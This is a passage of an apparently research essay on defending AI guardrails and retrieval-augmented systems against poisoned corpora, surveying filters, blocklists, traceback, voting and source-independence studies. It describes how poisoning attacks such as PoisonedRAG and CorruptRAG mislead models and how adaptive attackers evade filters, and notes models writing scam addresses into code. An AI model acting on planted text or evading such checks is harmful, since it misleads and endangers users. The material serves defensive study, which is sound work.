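Soapstones, a project by the essay's author, applies the same idea to guidance for AI agents. It is a public collection of instructions that agents write for one another. Moderators check each upload for attacks, and the agent's owner checks it for passwords and other secrets the agent may have included by mistake. Soapstones is closer to a guardrail's guidance corpus than a package registry is, but the essay gives no results for it.

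### Filters on retrieved text

If a bad entry gets into a corpus anyway, a filter can remove it after retrieval and before the model receives it. Four recent filters check for different signs of poisoning. All four protect question-answering systems, and none was tested on a guardrail's corpus.

In *ShieldRAG*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues trained a retriever to avoid toxic texts as well as irrelevant ones. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues built FilterRAG, which removes texts that repeat too many words from the question and its likely answer.

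*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) has three layers. The first sorts the retrieved texts into groups by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second removes texts that open by repeating the question. The third, which is optional, uses a language model to check whether each text contradicts what the model learned in training.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, look for several texts that resemble one another too closely. Their filter gives each group of three or more similar texts a score,

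suspicion = relevance to the question × log(group size + 1) × compactness,

and removes the group with the highest score. Compactness is higher when the texts in the group are closer in meaning.

| Filter | Attacks tested | Attack success, before and after | Genuine guidance lost | Attacker who adapts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldRAG | Two attacks that plant toxic texts | Toxic text in the top five for 33–99% of questions, then 0–3% | No false alarm rate; retrieval of correct texts fell by 2 points at most | Not tested |
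| FilterRAG | Two versions of PoisonedRAG | 82–94%, then 3–9% | No false alarm rate; correct answers fell by 3 to 8 points | Not tested |
| TRIS | Two versions of PoisonedRAG | 64–87%, then 3–14% | At least 12 of about 45 genuine texts per question in one test | 32% success, or 15% with the third layer |
| GuardRAG | Two versions of PoisonedRAG, and POISONCRAFT | 77–87%, then 2–8% | 11% with no attack; 36% when genuine texts paraphrase one another | 23% success |

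Where a study tested two versions of PoisonedRAG, the success rates are for the simpler one. The rates for FilterRAG and TRIS are with GPT-3.5, and those for GuardRAG are with Llama 2. The studies used different settings, so the table can't be used to rank the filters.

ShieldRAG has the lowest numbers, but it addresses a different problem, which is toxic text. An entry that politely describes a dangerous function as safe contains nothing toxic, so ShieldRAG would probably not remove it.

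FilterRAG's test was unusually easy because it ensured that every question retrieved two clean texts and two poisoned ones, and the system needed only two texts to answer. The result also depends on the filter's threshold. With GPT-4 on the MS-MARCO questions, a stricter threshold lowered the attack's success rate from 9% to 5% but also reduced correct answers from 84% to 62%. A genuine safety rule may use the same words as the request it covers, so this kind of filter could remove the rule a guardrail needs.

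TRIS retrieves 50 texts per question, which keeps five poisoned ones in the minority. With only five texts retrieved, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. SOSecure retrieves five posts and Class-RAG four examples, so either would have to retrieve many more before using such a filter. The third layer produced no judgement on ten questions about events after the model's training had ended, where a guardrail would most need outside guidance, though the other two layers removed all the poisoned texts in that test.

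GuardRAG can't detect a single poisoned text, because it needs a group of three. It may also mistake honest agreement for an attack, because it looks for texts that are similar in meaning and relevant to the request. Forum posts that give the same warning about a dangerous setting fit that description. When the researchers tested it with genuine texts that paraphrased one another, correct answers fell from 90% to 72%.

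False alarms matter a lot because most lookups involve no attack. GuardRAG removed an average of 1.14 of the ten texts retrieved for an ordinary question. If one lookup in 1,000 contained poison, GuardRAG would remove about 1,140 genuine texts for each poisoned lookup. Some would be expendable near-duplicates, but others could be important.

Attackers who know about a filter do better against it. When attackers reworded their texts, their success rate against TRIS on Natural Questions rose from 3% to 32%. TRIS's third layer brought that down to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question, which is too slow for a guardrail that checks every action. Against GuardRAG, attackers who used the filter's feedback to choose their texts succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without a filter. Both filters still helped, but the low attack success rates in their main tests are best treated as results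 against unprepared attackers. The same caution applies to CLD-KB, the detector for false policy rules.

### Blocklists and the Scam2Prompt audit

A blocklist names packages, websites or other entries that someone has already identified as harmful. Checking a blocklist is fast and should cause few false alarms, but it can't stop anything that nobody has reported yet.

Keeping a list current takes constant work. GitHub's advisory database added more than 6,500 warnings about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) explains that in July GitHub began importing warnings from a second collection, run by the Open Source Security Foundation. Dependabot can then alert projects that use a listed package.

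Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, show what can happen when nobody checks a blocklist. They started with two public lists of scam websites and found 28,570 pages that still worked. Language models turned the text of those pages into realistic programming requests. Four models, in some cases the same ones that wrote the requests, then wrote code for them without searching the web. The researchers describe all four as 2024 releases.

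On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one of three detection services flagged as malicious. The requests came from scam pages, so this is not the rate for ordinary programming. The models had no guidance corpus to consult, so the addresses must have come from their training or the requests.

The researchers then collected 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced malicious addresses, and gave them to seven models released in 2025. On this deliberately hard set, the share of requests that led to a malicious address ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek V3.1. Gemini's low rate came largely from refusing 40% of the requests. Among the programs it completed, 22.3% contained a malicious address, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

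The next test provides direct evidence about guardrails, though these had no corpus to consult. The researchers gave them the malicious programs from the seven models.

- Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, with a Nemotron safety model, detected between 0% and 0.7% of the malicious programs, depending on which model had written them.
- OpenAI's moderation service detected none of 3,452.
- Llama Guard 3 detected 291 of 3,452 (8.4%), or 517 (15%) when it received the request together with the code.

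These guardrails judge whether a text is harmful, but code containing a scam address looks much like any other code. A simple lookup could do better than a large safety model here.

Web search was only a partial substitute. When the researchers let GPT-4o search and told it to check every address in its code, its rate of malicious programs on the hard set fell from 50.04% to 29.41%. In some failures, the search found nothing and GPT-4o used the address anyway. In others, the results didn't clearly identify the scam, or the model had the evidence and didn't act on it.

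Chen and colleagues recommend extracting every address from finished code and checking it with a detection service before the user receives the code. In their experiment, this would have caught every malicious program, but only because they used those services to decide which programs were malicious. The experiment therefore can't measure how many scam addresses the services missed.

There is good evidence that individual lists have gaps. The audit found 62 scam sites missing from a major blocklist, whose maintainers confirmed and added them. The models' training data ended before August 2024, so many of the sites had probably been active for more than a year. Scammers can also change addresses faster than maintainers can update the lists. By August 2025, the fake Solana interface had moved to a new domain.

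### Removal and traceback

A source can delete an entry once someone has confirmed that it is malicious. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reported 219 malicious packages to PyPI, which removed them all, but they had already been downloaded 39,420 times in three months. The paper also found more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI's major mirrors, which keep copies of its packages.

A guardrail's corpus is often a copy too, like SOSecure's, so deleting an entry at the source doesn't remove it from the corpus. An operator can reduce this problem by regularly checking the corpus against its sources and removing any entries that have been deleted there.

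Sometimes the operator knows that a verdict was wrong but not which entry caused it. Suppose a guardrail retrieved five entries, logged them, and then approved a dangerous command. The operator can repeat the decision five times, leaving out a different entry each time. If the guardrail blocks the command only when the third entry is missing, that entry is the likely cause.

This method fails if two of the entries are poisoned and either is enough to mislead the guardrail, because removing one leaves the other in place. Repeating the decision with only one entry at a time solves that problem, and would have worked on every successful attack in Dahal and Xiong's five-text test. RAGForensics, a 2025 research system, automates the search by having a language model pick out the retrieved texts responsible for a reported wrong answer.

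A suspect entry may turn out to be innocent, so a person should review it before anyone deletes it.

Traceback can begin only after someone notices a mistake. A user whose request is wrongly blocked has a reason to complain, but an attacker whose dangerous request gets through will keep quiet, so the operator may not find out until after it has caused harm. Checking a random sample of approved requests could reveal some of these cases earlier, but it could easily miss a rare attack.

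## Does asking several sources protect against one that is poisoned?

Suppose a guardrail asks three sources whether an action is safe and follows the majority. If each source is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that two or more are wrong together is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If the three sources are copies of one original, they all make the same mistakes, and the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

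Those figures are for accidental errors. An attacker who controls one of three independent sources can make it wrong every time, and the majority is then wrong whenever at least one of the other two is wrong. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, compared with 2.8% without an attacker. This is still far better than relying on the poisoned source alone. An attacker who controls two of the three sources can decide every verdict.

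Researchers have tested most of the defences below on question-answering systems, so the results are indirect evidence about guardrails.

### One answer per passage

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single poisoned passage can affect how the model interprets the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built RobustRAG to prevent this. The model answers the question once for each passage, without access to the rest, and the system then combines the answers, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

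For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose the correct answer leads its closest rival by L votes when every passage is genuine. A poisoned passage that replaces a genuine one can take a vote from the leader and give one to the rival, which cuts the lead by two. After m such replacements, the lead is at least L − 2m, so the correct answer is certain to win if

L > 2m.

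An 8–2 vote has a lead of six. Two poisoned passages could reduce it to 6–4, which still gives the right answer, but three could produce a 5–5 tie. The same rule applies to CaseLaw, the moderation system in which up to 16 past cases vote on a post, so a unanimous vote of 16 would survive seven poisoned cases.

Xiang and colleagues count slightly differently. Because an attacker who adds m texts pushes out only the m lowest-ranked passages, their method requires the leading answer to be ahead by more than m votes among the passages that remain. In the worst case, when all the displaced passages had voted for the leader, this is the same as L > 2m.

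Free-text answers are harder to combine because a model may word the same answer in several ways. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. With ten usable answers, it keeps only keywords that appear in at least two, which removes any word found only in the poisoned answer. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

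This design makes it possible to prove that nothing an attacker writes in one of the ten passages could make the answer to a particular question wrong. Xiang and colleagues proved this for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, using two models that are now old, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The attacks they tried succeeded at most 15% of the time. When five of the ten passages were poisoned, they could not prove any answer safe.

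RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system, and its accuracy on harmless question-answering tests fell by at most 7 percentage points.

A guardrail that returns "safe" or "unsafe" resembles the multiple-choice case, which has the stronger guarantees. But those guarantees require that genuine passages containing the answer outnumber the poisoned ones, and a recently discovered flaw may have only one or two relevant threads. In the earlier fact-checking tests, judging passages separately and voting helped the attacker. Voting would also have failed in the military system where false policy rules filled most of the slots.

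### Removing poison before the model answers

Later defences try to remove poisoned texts first. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the retrieved texts into two groups by meaning and discards a group if its texts are suspiciously alike. The model then generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining texts and answers from whichever it rates as more reliable. The table shows the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

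| Share of retrieved texts poisoned | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 2% |

TrustRAG did worst when only one text in five was poisoned, because a single text doesn't form a group. When all the texts were poisoned, 83% of its answers were still correct, and those answers almost certainly came from the model's training. In effect, TrustRAG uses the model's own knowledge as a second source. That works well for encyclopedia questions, but a guardrail mainly needs a corpus for things the model doesn't know.

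Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, bring in more genuine texts instead. Their defence, RAGuard, retrieves 15 texts where an ordinary system would retrieve five. It removes texts that match the question unusually closely, and texts in which either half has improbable wording or the two halves differ sharply in how predictable they are. The best five of the remaining texts go to the model. (*RAGuard* (2026) is a different defence with the same name.)

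With five poisoned texts per question, RAGuard answered correctly 97% to 99.9% of the time. Its accuracy began to fall above seven, because most questions had at most five relevant genuine texts in the corpus. Cheng and colleagues also found that TrustRAG discarded 55% of the genuine texts for Natural Questions during a PoisonedRAG attack, and 20.5% without an attack. If a guardrail lost that much of its guidance, it would often have to decide without the rule it needed.

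### The May 2025 benchmark

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. It also tests the effect of adding a medium or large number of extra correct texts to the corpus. These are the success rates of two attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved texts.

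| Condition | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG (stronger version) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 62% | 88% |
| Medium amount of extra correct texts | 11% | 50% |
| Large amount of extra correct texts | 3% | 20% |
| Perplexity detector | 60% | 89% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% |

Adding correct texts worked because the system had originally retrieved only one for most questions, leaving the other slots open to the attacker. This defense weakened CorruptRAG less because each of that attack's texts is designed to be persuasive on its own. On MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG still succeeded 44% of the time when the large number of correct texts was added.

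The perplexity detector, which flags text that a language model would be unlikely to predict, made almost no difference, and neither did the benchmark's other pure detector. RobustRAG's test was unusually hard, because the retrieval scores imply that poisoned texts filled more than 90% of the slots.

An operator could dilute poisoned text by adding several well-matched entries on the requests an attacker is most likely to target. The operator would need to know the right guidance in advance, and the added entries may conflict with filters that look for similar texts, such as the one Jiao and colleagues built. Yang and colleagues, who built ShieldRAG, point out that such filters also have trouble with poisoned texts made by a mix of methods, because the texts don't form one tight group.

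### When several sources are really one

Extra versions of a correct entry help by taking up slots, but they add no new evidence, and an attacker can also fill slots with repeated entries. A translation, a cross-posted answer or a fork (a separately maintained copy of a code repository) looks like another source even if nobody has checked the original. Nearly all of the 237 repositories that told agents to run react-codeshift had copied one mistake, and the fake Solana documentation on four platforms all came from one group.

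Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, discusses a formula for how many independent sources a set of reports is worth. If there are m reports and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the effective number is

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)).

If the correlation between reports is 0.5, five reports count as about 1.7 (5/3) uncorrelated reports, and adding more cannot raise the total above two.

Bara had a language model read invented company memos and estimate revenue, then combined the estimates as if they were independent to calculate a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Averaging the 32 reports reduced the variance of the error by about 18%, whereas it would have fallen by about 65% if the model's reading mistakes had been independent. Asking the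 same model to read a memo again is therefore a poor substitute for finding another source.

Using several agents doesn't solve this either. In one test from *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared the same evidence accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or had a judge review the original material.

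Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. This is a lower bound, because the sample left out most of the full collection. Comparable figures for forum answers and software documentation are hard to find.

They also tested whether copies persuade AI judges, which had to decide whether to accept a claim, a task similar to a guardrail's. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims about invented people that each judge accepted.

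| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation even when the prompt said they weren't. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to that note but also rejected true claims, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the copies as one report. It also accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) similarly found that models prefer repeated information even when repetition adds no new source, and that instructions to consider credibility weaken this preference but don't remove it.

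A more reliable remedy is to find the copies and show the judge only one of each. In a test with real articles and inserted false claims, this cut the share of copied falsehoods that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%. But copies can be hard to find. Text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second detector, which compared names and figures, caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles. However, it recognised only 17% of the stories that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add details.

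Even a good detector gives weak protection if the guardrail only requires two separate sources. If the detector misses 8% of copies and the attacker publishes ten, the chance that at least one passes as a new source is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. The requirement would also exclude a genuine warning that only one person has published so far. Neither detector helps against separate accounts that coordinate to post the same lie in different words, which Metales and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

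### Contradictions that a model notices but doesn't act on

A model may repeat a poisoned claim even after noticing that other sources contradict it. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to look for contradictions between the retrieved texts, ignore suspicious material and say "I don't know" when in doubt. The share of questions on which it endorsed the attacker's claim fell only from 34% to 24%. In the cases where it still endorsed the claim, the model had identified the contradiction in its written reasoning.

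They concluded that the model that writes the answer should never receive the retrieved text. Cordon-MAS divides the work between four components:

1. An extractor, the only component with access to the retrieved texts, turns them into short factual claims and records the source of each one.
2. An auditor compares the claims and rejects risky ones.
3. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
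4. A synthesiser writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

The auditor gives each claim a score,

risk = influence × (1 − support),

where influence is how much the answer would change without the claim, and support is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. It rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. A false claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9, so the auditor rejects it. If half of the related claims support it, the score falls to 0.45 and it passes. A true warning that appears in only one document would also score 0.9, so this formula can't distinguish it from a lone lie.

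Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on five datasets, with poisoned texts from Confundo, an attack designed to survive the processing steps in realistic RAG systems. The attack succeeded 27.5% of the time with no defence, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. TrustRAG, which had done well against PoisonedRAG, lowered the rate only to 26.0%, so a defence's success against one attack is weak evidence that it will work against another.

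The 92.4% figure is somewhat uncertain because the test used only about 50 questions per dataset. On one dataset, the attack succeeded 2.0% of the time in the main test but 26.5% of the time on a different sample.

Cordon-MAS also declined to answer 40% of ordinary questions, and it cost 2.8 times as much to run as an undefended system. This is a reasonable trade for question answering, because about 49% of all questions still got a correct answer, compared with 53% without the defence, and most of the undefended system's mistakes became refusals. A guardrail that couldn't decide on 40% of harmless actions would have to block them or ask a person, and few users would put up with that for long.

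The attacker's most effective way around the audit is to plant several documents that support one another. Claims in these documents passed 70.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues argue that once the attacker controls enough of the corpus, comparing documents within it cannot solve this, and the system needs outside evidence, such as provenance or a verified reference. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) moves toward this by searching for one independent record that would settle a conflict between retrieved texts, instead of counting the texts on each side. Such a record must exist, and the search must be able to reach it.

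### Checks of a different kind

A guardrail can also use a check that doesn't consult the corpus. For code, the main options are static analysis and a trial run that records what the code does on an isolated computer with no real passwords or data.

Suppose a poisoned entry misleads a guardrail 40% of the time and static analysis misses the resulting flaw 30% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the attack succeeds 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time. A second guardrail that retrieves the same poisoned entry would probably help much less than static analysis. However, an attacker who knows which patterns the analysis covers can choose a flaw outside them, which returns the success rate to 40%. The analysis may also share a source with the guardrail if its rules come from the same public vulnerability records.

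Studies that directly test either check behind a guardrail with a poisoned corpus are hard to find, and the evidence from coding assistants is mixed. Static analysis can recognise familiar flaws, such as the command injection in SOSecure's example, but it failed in the experiment where poisoned documentation promoted an attacker's package.

A trial run could cover some of that gap, since it would execute the package as well as the code that imports it. It would probably have exposed the code that emptied the cryptocurrency trader's wallet, because a test with a worthless key would have shown the key leaving the computer. However, malware can stay inactive during a short test, and a package can download something different later. The trial run also has to be fully isolated from other systems, since a security company's scanner was among the victims of the package that Claude Mythos 5 published.

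Many guardrail decisions don't involve code, so there is nothing to analyse or run. For some of these, the operator can set a fixed limit in the scaffold, such as a maximum payment that no retrieved text can raise.
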